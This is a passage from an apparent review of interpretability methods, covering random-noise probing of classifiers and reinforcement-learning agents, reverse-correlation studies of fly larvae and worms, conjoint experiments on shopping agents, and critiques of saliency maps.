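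Giving the same probes to two classifiers is a useful check, because any difference between their maps beyond sampling error must come from the classifiers. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2015) did something similar with people. They drew random values for the features a vision system uses to describe an image, and converted each set of values back into a picture. Online workers judged whether 150,000 such pictures showed a given object. For sports balls, the average was red for workers in India and orange or brown for workers in the United States, which Vondrick and colleagues connect with cricket balls and basketballs. Both groups saw noise from the same distribution, so the noise alone cannot explain the difference.

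The workers' averages also helped find objects in real photographs. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the template for televisions scored 23.8 against 2.6 for chance, but the one for bottles scored only 6.0 against 4.5. The features came from a network trained on labelled photographs, so this noise, too, contained information from real images. Vondrick and colleagues also got competitive results with hand-designed features, which makes it less likely that the network's training explains the whole effect.

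### What a classifier could use and what it does use

Thoret's *PROISE* supplies code for a method that Thoret and three colleagues published in 2021. The method probes a classifier with either additive noise or Bubbles, which hides most of an input and reveals random parts. The team tried it on a convolutional network that reads digits, a support vector machine that separates speech from music, and a random forest that assigns neurophysiological recordings to stages of sleep. Random probing is well suited to the random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

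The team distinguishes two kinds of information. Discriminative information is the parts of the input that most influence the decision, which the team finds using Bubbles. Represented information, labeled "canonical" in the code, is the features most typical of each category as the classifier represents it, which the team finds using additive noise.

Additive noise and Bubbles can produce different maps of the same classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up the brightness of two patches and answers X if the total is high and Y if it is low. In the pictures it sorts, patch 1 is bright in X and dark in Y, while patch 2 is equally bright in both. Additive noise varies both patches, so its map gives them equal weight. Bubbles gives patch 2 no weight, because revealing it provides the same evidence whichever picture is behind the mask. The additive map shows which patches would affect the classifier's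 answer if they varied, while the Bubbles map shows which patches separate these particular pictures. This agrees with the formula that Murray and Gold derived for Bubbles.

The names for these results vary more than the calculations do. In a later study, the same group used additive noise and called the result "discriminative information", which they had previously called "represented features". The newer name is reasonable for two classes, since subtracting one average from the other estimates the filter that separates the classes. Comparing such studies therefore requires checking which noise the experimenters used and what they averaged, rather than relying on the label.

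In the 2021 experiments, the maps were easy to read for all three classifiers, and the method matched leading alternatives in quantitative comparisons on convolutional networks. The comparisons are the better evidence, because readability was a poor predictor of accuracy in Borji and Lin's work.

### A newer use on voices

In the later study, *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (2024), Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues recorded 22 women reading from *The Count of Monte Cristo*, first after normal sleep and then after two nights of at most three hours of sleep each. They described every 15 seconds of speech with 22,528 numbers, which measure how the sound varies over time and across frequencies, and trained support vector machines to tell the two conditions apart. Classifiers trained on a single speaker averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on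 other speakers was only 56% accurate on a new speaker.

Thoret and colleagues reduced each speaker's input to the 30 patterns that varied most among the other speakers, and added noise to those patterns. Between 9,800 and 20,000 probes per classifier were then enough. White noise over all 22,528 inputs would have required many more.

They had not planted a known cause for the maps to recover, so they tested whether the maps were stable. They trained each classifier 50 times on different random selections of the recordings and correlated the resulting maps. The correlation averaged 0.91 for the single-speaker classifiers but 0.20 for the classifier trained on everyone, whose map they declined to interpret. The 0.91 somewhat overstates the stability, because any two selections shared about three-quarters of their recordings and every map for a speaker was a combination of the same 30 patterns.

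The single-speaker maps varied greatly. Some classifiers detected lost sleep from weaker variation at the rhythm of speech (roughly two to eight times a second), which fits the old idea that tired people sound flat. Others detected it from stronger variation, because those speakers had become more animated. A map averaged over all speakers would partly cancel these opposite effects, just as a map averaged over game frames can cancel the effect of a ball. The maps also differed in features related to the timbre of the voice.

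Random probing shows which features these classifiers use, but whether those features reflect sleep loss depends on the data. Thoret and colleagues showed that the classifiers separated recordings from before and after sleep loss better than they separated two recordings from the same condition. But all recordings from the same condition came from the same day, so anything else that changed between the two days would produce the same result.

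### Few replications, and busier fields nearby

Few studies since 2021 appear to have used random probing directly on trained classifiers, and even fewer, if any, appear to have independently replicated Borji and Lin's experiments. Nobody seems to have repeated the planted-patch test on a large modern network, where it would be most informative.

Activation maximization, a related method that has attracted more attention, adjusts an image step by step to drive a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) applied it to network models of the human brain and showed the resulting images to people in a scanner. The images reliably drove the brain regions they were designed for. Unlike a noise average, which shows how the response changes across a range of inputs, such an image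 shows a single input that produces a strong response.

Researchers still use reverse correlation on people. *FastACI* (2025) provides software for running and analysing hearing experiments, and Duwell and Greenberg (2025), in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, work on noise that makes visual experiments faster. Some researchers are trying to avoid such experiments. Because Bubbles needs so many trials, Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, test whether saliency maps from networks also explain human decisions. Their Bubbles experiment took about 36,000 trials to map 40 images and about 10,000 more to test the maps.

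Few people have probed networks this way, probably because most researchers who study classifiers have the weights and can calculate gradients instead. Computing time cannot explain it, since 46,000 probes would take about six seconds at the speed Borji and Lin recorded for ResNet152.

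## What random probing has found in agents and animals

Biologists studying animal behaviour have no weights or gradients to inspect, so several groups have used random probing. They record the whole animal's actions, such as turning or reversing, which are closer to a policy's choice of action than a single neuron's spikes are. They have also used the resulting maps to predict responses to new stimuli.

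### How fly larvae decide to turn

A fruit fly larva crawls in fairly straight runs. Between runs it stops, sweeps its head from side to side and sets off in a new direction. It ends a run sooner if conditions are getting worse, and it is more likely to start a new run if conditions improve during a head sweep. An experimenter can treat this behavior as a policy with two actions and ask which recent sensations trigger each one.

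In *Reverse-correlation analysis of navigation dynamics in Drosophila larva using optogenetics*, Hernandez-Nunez, Belina and colleagues (2015) used light to control what fruit fly larvae sensed. They bred larvae in which one type of smell neuron fires under red light, which larvae cannot normally see. Red lamps above the dish switched on and off at random while a camera followed the animals. They scored the light as +1 when on and −1 when off, then averaged the sequences that preceded each turn and each new run to get an action-triggered average for a whole animal.

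One neuron type responds to attractive odours. Across 2,752 changes between running and turning, the light was on less often than usual just before a turn and more often just before a new run. Another neuron type detects a repellent, and its pattern was reversed, with the light on more often before turns and less often before new runs. Control larvae, whose neurons did not respond to red light, showed no pattern in 4,677 changes. The light sequences were equally random in all three cases, so the differences came from the larvae.

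The larvae began to slow down about a second before they started sweeping their heads. Light during that last second may have arrived after the decision, just as a stimulus can arrive after a person has made a choice but before they report it.

Hernandez-Nunez and colleagues then built linear-nonlinear models from the averages. For the repellent neuron, an S-shaped curve fitted the rate of starting turns well (R² = 0.88), and a straight line fitted the rate of ending them less well (R² = 0.50). Both figures describe the fit to the data used to build the model. The researchers also tested the model's predictions for a light that came on and stayed on, and for new random flicker. The predictions closely followed the measured rates, except for the rate of ending turns long after the light had come on. Turns usually last less than four seconds, so the filter for ending them cannot cover a longer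 history.

Gepner, Mihovilovic Skanata and colleagues (2015), in *Computations underlying Drosophila photo-taxis, odor-taxis, and multi-sensory integration*, used a different kind of noise, a random walk in brightness whose successive changes are independent and Gaussian. Larvae respond mainly to changes in light, not to its level. If the level itself were white noise, an unusually bright moment would probably be followed by a dimmer one, so a rise would tend to precede a fall. Averaging the light around turns would then show a fall after them even if nothing about the turns caused it. Someone probing a policy that responds to movement must also choose whether to make a quantity or its changes white.

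The averages showed that larvae use about the last 2.5 seconds of stimulus changes when deciding whether to turn, giving the most weight to changes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds before the turn. For light and attractive odours, the size of the turn depended on the last 10 to 15 seconds. A single average over all turns would hide this difference between the decision to turn and the size of the turn.

Without further adjustment, the models predicted the time course of responses to sudden steps in light surprisingly well. However, for every stimulus except simulated carbon dioxide, the real response lasted longer than predicted, and turning stayed unexpectedly low after a favourable step. This is probably due to a slower process that the model lacks. The larvae also changed slightly during the 20-minute experiment. The averages from the first and second halves matched, but the strength of the response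 differed slightly.

### Testing how two senses combine

Gepner and colleagues also used random probing to decide between two accounts of how larvae combine smell and sight. They varied blue light, which larvae see, independently of red light, which activated a smell neuron. Let x₁ be the output of the smell filter and x₂ the output of the light filter, each scaled to a variance of 1. If separate circuits start turns, the turn rate is

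f(x₁) + g(x₂)

If the larva adds the two signals before deciding, the rate is

h(0.84x₁ + 0.54x₂)

where the weights come from fitting the model to the data.

Under the first account, the product x₁x₂ must average zero before turns, because each part of the rate depends on only one of two independent signals. The measured average was 0.23, which is evidence against separate circuits. Covariance analysis detects this kind of joint effect. An average of zero would have been less informative, because a larva that added the signals and responded linearly would also produce it.

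The accounts also predict different responses to conflicting cues. Larvae increase their turning after an unfavourable change more than they reduce it after a favourable one. Separate circuits would therefore produce extra turning when one cue improves and the other worsens. In the experiment, the effects of the two changes cancelled out, as the second account predicts. Gepner and colleagues had to refit the response curves for this test, but the second account fitted better with four free parameters than the first did with six.

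The same approach could show whether a policy combines two features early or handles them separately. An action-triggered average for each feature would look much the same in either case.

Experimenters can also measure higher-order kernels of behaviour if the stimulus has only a few varying elements. *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability* reports second- and third-order kernels for turning in flies. The stimulus was a repeating block of three or four bars, each randomly light or dark. Even so, the second-order kernel is an average over 72 flies.

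### Worms that ignore touch while turning

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has six neurons that detect gentle touch. In *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation* (2018), Liu, Sharma and colleagues made these neurons respond to light, then shone light of randomly varying brightness on the worms. Software sorted the worms' movements into nine behaviours, including turns, two kinds of reversal and several speeds of forward movement. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the light around all the transitions into it, which numbered more than 50,000.

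Six of the nine averages were distinguishable from those for shuffled stimuli. The averages for reversals were single broad humps, which suggests that the worm adds up touch over about three seconds. The average for the fastest forward movement had a positive part followed by a negative part, so a worm tends to speed up when touch is decreasing. The same six neurons were active throughout, so the differences in shape must come from how the worm processes their signals over time. Unlike white noise, the brightness stayed similar for about half a second at a time. This blurs the averages slightly but cannot explain shapes several seconds long.

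Liu and colleagues then used each average as a stimulus for the worms. If the linear-nonlinear model is right, a pattern shaped like the filter should drive the behaviour more strongly than any other pattern of the same overall strength. Five of the six patterns made the matching behaviour more common, three of them significantly, and none made it significantly less common. The model also predicted the general course of the response to light that steadily rose and fell, though not every detail.

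The response depended on what the worm was already doing. A pattern that slows worms made those at a moderate speed less likely to speed up to the next level, but it made the fastest worms more likely to slow to that level. Pooling all transitions into that level would mix these opposite effects.

Worms seemed to ignore touch completely while turning. None of the averages for leaving a turn passed the significance test, and neither flashes of light nor taps on the dish changed what the worms did next. But turns are brief and rare, so only 15 flashes at a given intensity had occurred during turns. To collect more data, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a system that detects when a worm starts to turn and shines light on it (*A high-throughput method to deliver targeted optogenetic stimulation to moving C. elegans*). The system delivered more than 9,700 usable stimuli at the start of turns,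 and the results confirmed that turning suppresses reversals in response to touch. An experimenter with a simulator can probe a rare state more easily by saving the agent and the game in that state and starting every probe from there.

The averages had shown when worms stop responding to touch, but not which cells are responsible. This is the difference Marmarelis described between functional and structural identification. *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* used a different kind of experiment to trace the suppression to neurons that help control movement. When the experimenters silenced those neurons, turning worms responded to touch again.

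Animals may also process a stimulus differently when they control it. *Sensorimotor integration enhances temperature stimulus processing* reports that young zebrafish whose own swimming changed the water temperature processed heat differently from fish that experienced a replay of those changes. A recurrent policy could show the same difference, which is another reason to compare replayed games with live ones.

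### The nearest work on trained agents

Published examples of spike-triggered averaging or Wiener analysis applied to a policy trained by reinforcement learning are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest candidates are studies of agents that already receive random input. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, for example, describes recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning to make decisions from noisy evidence. An experimenter could average the evidence that preceded each choice without adding any noise. Repeating this for several agents would be wise, because retraining the same kind of agent could produce an agent with quite different accuracy.

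Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also use random noise, but they add it to the policy's actions instead of its observations. They want to know why a policy succeeds or fails, so the response they record is the total reward. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a pattern of small Gaussian shifts, one for each action at each time step.
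2. Run the policy 100 times with that pattern, adding the shift to whatever action the policy chooses.
3. Repeat this for 100,000 different patterns, which gives 10 million runs.
4. Fit a much simpler model of how the shifts change the reward.

In the simple model, one function turns the whole pattern of shifts into a single number, J. Another turns the recorded states and actions into a single number, Z. The total reward Y then follows

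Y = αZ + noise

and the shifts act on the reward only by adding J to Z. The fitting procedure adjusts the two functions until the model's distributions of Z and Y under each pattern match the recorded runs as closely as possible. To keep the result readable, Kekić and colleagues build each function as a sum of separate curves, one for each variable at each time step. They can then draw a map showing which values of, say, the angle at step 30 go with high or low reward. The sum has no terms for combinations, so the map cannot show that an angle is harmful only at a certain speed.

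They set the strength of the shifts by increasing it until performance began to fall noticeably. Stronger shifts give a clearer signal but, like strong noise on a game frame, change the behaviour the experimenter is trying to explain.

### What the shifts revealed about two tasks

The first task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth. The experimenters shifted the torque for the first 75 of 200 steps and recorded the reward from the remaining steps.

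For one policy, the map linked high reward to clockwise swings that started on the right, and low reward to anticlockwise swings that started on the left. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation of the same work, confirms the difference with average rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, where values closer to zero are better. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions are random, so the bias must come from the policy.

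For a second policy, the map showed that more negative torque would raise the reward, particularly towards the end of the shifted period. The recordings showed that the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full circle to recover. More negative torque at the top would have prevented this.

The second task was simulated robot table tennis, in which an arm with four joints and eight artificial muscles returns balls to a target. According to the map, it was good to swing the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and bad to swing forward too early. The map also marked balls as difficult if they were heading for the outer edge of the table or bouncing close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

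The findings about the ball and the arm need different interpretations. The policy cannot affect the ball's path before the racket hits it, so a link between that path and the reward shows which balls the policy handles badly. Although the shifts to the muscles were random, the resulting joint angles also depended on the ball, so an early forward swing might partly be a sign of a difficult ball rather than the cause of the poor return.

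Before the two robotic tasks, Kekić and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial systems with known answers. It recovered those answers, which shows that the fitting works when the assumptions hold. The robotic tasks had no known answers, so the evidence there comes from how well the maps agree with separate measurements.

### Why reward does not explain a choice

The results of Kekić and colleagues cannot replace an action-triggered average, because they do not show what in the frame caused the agent's action. For example, if shifting the paddle to the left at step 40 raises the score, we learn that the agent should have gone further left, but not what in the frame made it go right.

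The difference is clearest for a good policy. Suppose a policy leaves a pendulum at an angle of 0.2, the reward is minus the square of the final angle, and a shift d changes that angle by 0.1d. The reward is then

−(0.2 + 0.1d)²

If d is standard Gaussian noise, the average of reward times shift is −0.04, which means that pushing in the negative direction would increase the reward. If the policy already brings the pendulum to exactly zero, the average is zero. The nonlinear maps that Kekić and colleagues use could still show that shifts in either direction reduce the reward. But neither result would show which observations the policy uses to balance the pendulum.

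Their method would also have to change for the game agent, because the agent's actions are discrete and a small number can't be added to an action such as "left". Kekić and colleagues suggest perturbing the continuous numbers from which a policy draws a discrete action, which for the game agent are its logits. For policies that receive images, they expect to need an extra step to extract objects or important regions before applying the method.

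### Changing the environment and watching agents behave

An experimenter can also change one feature of the agent's world at a time instead of adding noise. In the maze experiment described earlier, Déletang and colleagues found that one of two equally successful agents based its choice on the floor. The table below gives their estimates, from 1,000 runs, of how often each agent's choice matched a feature they had set independently.

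| Feature set by the experimenters | Agent trained with floor and reward always linked | Agent trained on every combination |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the reward | 47–54% | 99.6% |
| Type of floor | 99% | 50–52% |

The contrast is large enough to interpret without a significance test. Two binary features give a complete answer here, whereas a pixel map would have required thousands of probes, and the viewer would still have had to recognize a patch of texture as the floor.

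Déletang and colleagues propose a similar test for memory. An agent can store information internally or in its surroundings, for example by standing on one side of a corridor. The two strategies look the same from outside, but moving the agent to the other side halfway through the run distinguishes them, because this corrupts the external memory and leaves the internal one intact.

These tests depend on a good hypothesis. Déletang and colleagues point out that it is easier to discover that an agent ignores the reward than to discover what it follows instead.

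Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, look for hypotheses by studying agents as ethologists study animals. Their recurrent agents search for food and water, avoid predators and sleep when tired. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, and the agents see only the nearest 9 by 11. The agents explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had found earlier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used regression to find which features of a patch's history predicted a return. The agents favoured patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators, but showed no preference for patches near water.

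Nothing in this regression was randomized. An agent that stays longer at a patch will tend to eat more and meet more predators there, so food eaten and predators met are likely to vary together. If their effects are close to linear, regression can separate them, for the same reason that whitening can correct an average. A direct test would place predators at random and see whether the agent's later choices changed.

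Simmons-Edler and colleagues also decoded the agent's past and future positions from its memory, but this does not show that the agent uses that information. Their evidence that memory matters in general is stronger, because agents performed much worse with a network that had no memory instead of the recurrent one.

### Randomizing what a language-reading agent sees

An experimenter can probe an agent that reads text by randomizing the facts that the text presents. Political scientists and market researchers call this a conjoint experiment when they do it with people. Text has no real equivalent of pixel noise, because replacing letters at random soon produces nonsense and replacing whole words usually changes several aspects of the meaning at once. Comparing a conjoint experiment with white noise is only an analogy, but the two methods share the important step of varying many features independently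 and relating them to a choice.

Suppose an agent chooses between two pairs of headphones 1,000 times. For each listing, the experimenter randomly sets the price to $40 or $60 and randomly decides whether to add a "recommended" badge. Each version appears in about half of the 2,000 listings:

| Version | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1,000 | 640 | 0.64 |
| $60 | 1,000 | 360 | 0.36 |
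| With badge | 1,000 | 550 | 0.55 |
| Without badge | 1,000 | 450 | 0.45 |

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) call each share a marginal mean. The difference between two of them is the average marginal component effect, the average effect of changing one attribute while the others vary as they do in the experiment. Here the effect of the lower price is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the effect of the badge is 0.10. Each has a standard error of about 0.02, so both are clearly different from zero.

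The calculation is nearly the same as for an action-triggered average. Each chosen listing scores +1 if it had the low price and −1 if it had the high price. The sum of these scores divided by the number of listings shown is 280/2,000 = 0.14, which is half the price effect.

The effect can seem smaller than the preference behind it because both listings have the same price in half of the choices, and price cannot influence the agent in those. An effect of 0.28 means that the agent picks the cheaper listing 78% of the time when the prices differ.

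### What an average effect can hide

Suppose another agent always picks the cheaper product and looks at the customer rating only to break ties. With two possible prices and two possible ratings, the effect of price is 0.50 and the effect of rating is 0.25. No rating would persuade this agent to pay more, but someone reading these figures might conclude that a good enough one would. To find out, the experimenter has to offer a product with a much better rating at a higher price.

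The effect of rating also depends on the other listings. If the experimenter uses ten prices instead of two, ties occur in 10% of choices instead of 50%, and the effect of rating falls from 0.25 to 0.05 even though the agent has not changed. A Wiener kernel depends on the strength of the noise in a similar way, so both kinds of result need to be reported with a description of the inputs that produced them.

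Effects can also cancel out. If a badge makes a cheap product more attractive but an expensive one seem suspicious, its average effect may be zero. The usual remedy is to calculate the effect separately for cheap and expensive products, which Hung and colleagues call a conditional effect. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer choices for each estimate, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes.

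Some random combinations may be unlike anything the agent normally encounters. For example, an agent could treat a famous brand at a tenth of its usual price as a likely counterfeit, and the experiment would then measure its response to suspicious offers. Experimenters can exclude such combinations, but the attributes are then no longer independent, and the analysis has to account for that.

### Shopping agents and simulated voters

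*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) applies this kind of randomization to shopping pages shown to leading AI agents. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether an agent bought it, and the favoured positions differed between models. Lower prices, better ratings and more reviews made a purchase more likely, as expected, but the size of these effects varied widely between models. Like people, the agents tended to favour the top row and respond to endorsements, although the experiments on people used different designs.

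Randomization separates the effect of a product's position from the effect of its quality. On an ordinary shopping site, the best-selling product may be at the top because it is good, so frequent purchases from the top row are weak evidence of a position effect. When the experimenter shuffles the products, each one appears in every position equally often. On a page with eight products, an agent that ignored position would then choose each position 12.5% of the time, and any consistent departure from that would be an effect of position.

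The results also changed when a company upgraded its model, so effect sizes measured in 2025 are not reliable estimates for current agents, even those sold under the same name. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes that developers or evaluators publish a regularly updated profile for each agent, listing how strongly the agent responds to position, price, endorsements and other attributes.

Hung and colleagues gave language models the demographic details of people who had taken part in six published studies, on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. They then presented the models with the same choices those people had faced. They deliberately used inexpensive or older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

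The models often chose each attribute about as frequently as people did, and sometimes reproduced the direction of its effect. They did much worse at reproducing the combinations of attributes people chose, the size of the effects, the differences between groups and the choices of individuals. The estimates also varied between models. Even the partial agreement might be misleading, because the models could have learned the published results during training.

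Even if two agents have similar average effects, they may combine the attributes differently when making decisions. A better comparison gives both agents the same new pairs and counts how often they choose the same option.

### Attributes that nobody thought to vary

Conjoint experiments can detect the effects of only the attributes that the experimenter varies. A shopping experiment that varies price, rating and position will not reveal that an agent favours any description containing the word "official". The experiments on larvae and worms were similarly limited because the light could act only on the neurons that the experimenters had chosen. White noise, by contrast, changed every pixel, so it could reveal the patch that Borji and Lin planted in their training images.

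An experimenter can at least detect that the agent responds to something the randomized attributes don't include. Suppose the experiment uses 50 real product descriptions and assigns prices, ratings, badges and positions to them at random. Each description then gets good and bad attributes equally often, so if nothing else matters, all 50 should win about half of their comparisons. If one wins 80%, the agent must be responding to something in its text. The experimenter can then remove or replace one sentence at a time, with everything else still randomized, until the advantage disappears.

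## Are the results more faithful than saliency maps?

Researchers who want to see what a game agent responds to usually make saliency maps, which Huber and colleagues sort into three families. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Propagation methods divide the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. Perturbation methods alter part of the frame and measure how the output changes. Random probing also alters the frame and measures the output, so there is no obvious reason to expect its maps to be more faithful.

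### How saliency methods score a pixel

An experimenter who has the weights can calculate the gradient for one frame in a single backward pass through the network. Greydanus and colleagues found such maps of Atari agents hard to interpret, and point out that moving a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any real frame. They blur one small region at a time instead:

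I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here, I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft-edged spot that fades from 1 at its centre towards 0. The spot's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that these maps are easier to interpret because blurring is a small, meaningful change that can, for example, make the ball's position less certain.

Greydanus and colleagues read too much into their saliency maps of a Pong agent. While the ball was approaching, blurring it had little effect, and almost nothing stood out except the agent's own paddle. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the newest frame, and the agent had a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. The maps therefore don't show that the agent was ignoring the ball. Deflecting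 the ball in mid-flight would test whether it was.

SARFA, the measure that Puri and colleagues designed to leave out irrelevant chess pieces, works with blurring or any other change. It converts the agent's action values into probabilities and combines two quantities. One is Δp, the drop in the probability of the chosen action when the experimenter alters a feature. The other is D, which measures how much the same change rearranges the probabilities of the remaining actions among themselves (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The score is

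S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for "left", 0.2 for "stay" and 0.1 for "right". Hiding the ball changes them to 0.3, 0.47 and 0.23, while hiding a lamp changes them to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Both lower the probability of "left" by 0.4. With the ball hidden, "stay" is still twice as likely as "right", so D is 0 and the ball scores 0.57. With the lamp hidden, "right" is six times as likely as "stay", so D is 0.59 and the lamp scores 0.49. But the lamp matters more for explaining why the agent went left and not right, because hiding it reduces the lead of "left" over "right" by 2.6 logits, compared with 1.7 for the ball.

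Puri and colleagues gave forty players fifteen chess puzzles. The players solved 57% of them without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and 41% with maps that used the formula of Greydanus and colleagues. The Greydanus maps lowered the score, presumably because players trusted them. These results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the experiment tested whether a map helps a person find the right move, and Stockfish may have found the move in some other way.

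RISE is the closest of these methods to random probing. It multiplies the frame by N random masks, each of which leaves any given pixel visible with probability p, and scores the pixel as

S = (1/pN) Σ qᵢMᵢ

where qᵢ is the value of the chosen action under mask i, and Mᵢ is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. (Real masks have soft edges, with values in between.) With enough masks, S converges on the average value when the pixel is visible, which equals

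overall average + (1 − p) × (average when visible − average when hidden)

The overall average is the same for every pixel, so the pattern in the map comes entirely from the difference between showing a pixel and hiding it. Bubbles would give the same pattern if the experimenter recorded action values instead of correct answers.

The two calculations differ in one detail. Bubbles divides by the number of times a pixel was visible, and RISE divides by the expected number, pN. With 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, a pixel is visible about 2,000 times, give or take 32. If action values are around 10, this variation alone adds an error of about 0.16 to each pixel's score. If hiding the ball lowers the value by 0.2, the ball's pixels score only 0.1 higher than the others, so the error may hide them. Dividing by the actual count, as in Bubbles, removes this error.

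### Which differences are real

SmoothGrad, like an action-triggered average, averages many samples, so the number of probes is not a fundamental difference between them. With the same noise and the same smooth output, the two methods converge on the same map, so random probing with that noise can be more widely applicable but not more faithful.

Saliency maps and spike-triggered averages can both cover one game state or many. Experimenters usually draw a saliency map for one frame and compute a spike-triggered average over a whole recording, but they can also compute a spike-triggered average by adding noise around one frame, or average saliency maps over hundreds of frames.

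The results do depend on how the experimenter changes the frame, and on whether they change one region at a time or many together. Suppose the agent can steer using either the ball or the ball's shadow. The logit for left is 2 higher than the logit for right if at least one of them is visible, and the two logits are equal if both are hidden. Hiding either one alone leaves the difference at 2, so a method that hides one region at a time gives both a score of zero. Random masks sometimes hide both. With p = 0.5, the average difference is 2 when the ball is visible and 1 when it is hidden, so the ball gets a nonzero score, and so does the shadow. Weak additive noise would probably miss both, because it never hides either.

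Additive noise has the advantage in empty areas, because blurring them or masking them in the background colour doesn't change them.

| Method | Change to the frame | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny change to each pixel | Effects of larger changes, and responses that jump |
| Blurring or hiding regions singly | One region at a time | Features that duplicate each other, and empty areas |
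| RISE | Many random regions hidden together | Empty areas the same colour as the mask |
| Average with additive noise | All patches brightened or darkened at random | Effects that cancel, and effects of removing whole objects |

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, give a clear example of a gradient failing at a jump. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console in software that can calculate gradients through the whole machine. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves a cannon, but the machine stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which does not respond to a tiny change. The plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was therefore exactly zero. When they replaced the whole-number position with a smooth one, the gradient marked only the cannon's edges. An experimenter could also have found the joystick's effect without gradients, by pushing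 the joystick at random and averaging the screens that followed.

### Testing maps on networks with random weights

The best-known criticism of saliency maps comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer back, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods produced similar maps with trained and random weights, and such maps cannot be good evidence of what the network learned.

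Huber and colleagues ran the cumulative version on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. Besides the blur method's insensitivity to the output layer, they found high similarity for LIME on the one of their three measures that compares edges. LIME divides the frame into regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the region boundaries appear in every map whatever the weights are. LIME did well on the other two measures, which suggests that the problem was mainly with the edge measure.

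*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that a method can also fail the test because of the images used. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, both marked the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. But if a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a map of almost any network may highlight that object.

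Game frames often contain only a few objects. On a black screen with one ball and one paddle, blurring can affect only those two objects, so even an untrained network's map will highlight them. A high similarity between the trained and untrained networks' maps would then be due mostly to the frame.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to many other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they ran did not correct for the number of tests, it found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond. The paper describes a similar test on a language model with random weights. Many components of the model's activity correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained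 on that activity could partly predict which reviews were positive.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of those correlations. The correction does not help when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. A random network still passes on information about its input, so real patterns in the input also appear in its activity.

Maps from random probing are average gradients, so they should pass the basic randomisation test as gradient maps do. If the experimenter records the difference between two logits, the maps should also depend on the output layer much more than the blur maps did. These are predictions for additive noise. Random masks have the same limitation as blurring on a black screen.

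The usual significance tests would fail the salmon test, however, because an untrained policy also responds to its input. To find out whether training caused a pattern, the experimenter needs to compare the agent with untrained networks of the same design. Suppose the trained agent's map has 30% of its total weight on the ball. The experimenter maps 19 copies with fresh random weights, using the same frames and noise. If the highest share among the copies is 12%, training probably increased the agent's sensitivity to the ball, because the trained agent would rank first out of 20 by chance only 5% of the time. If several copies exceed 30%, the ball's share is not evidence of learning.

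*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations equally well. Random probing partly avoids this because independent noise determines a single best linear map. That map can still describe a nonlinear policy poorly, and people can still claim more than it supports.

### Testing the claims that people base on maps

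In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. The claims came from 11 papers in a set of 90. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this type, using versions of Breakout and of Amidar, a maze game, in which they could change the game's state and have the software redraw the screen. Blurring changes only the pixels, so it can produce frames that the game would never display.

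In Breakout, the tunnel through the wall of bricks was highly salient, but it became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the tunnel sideways should not have mattered much if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, as the high salience suggested.

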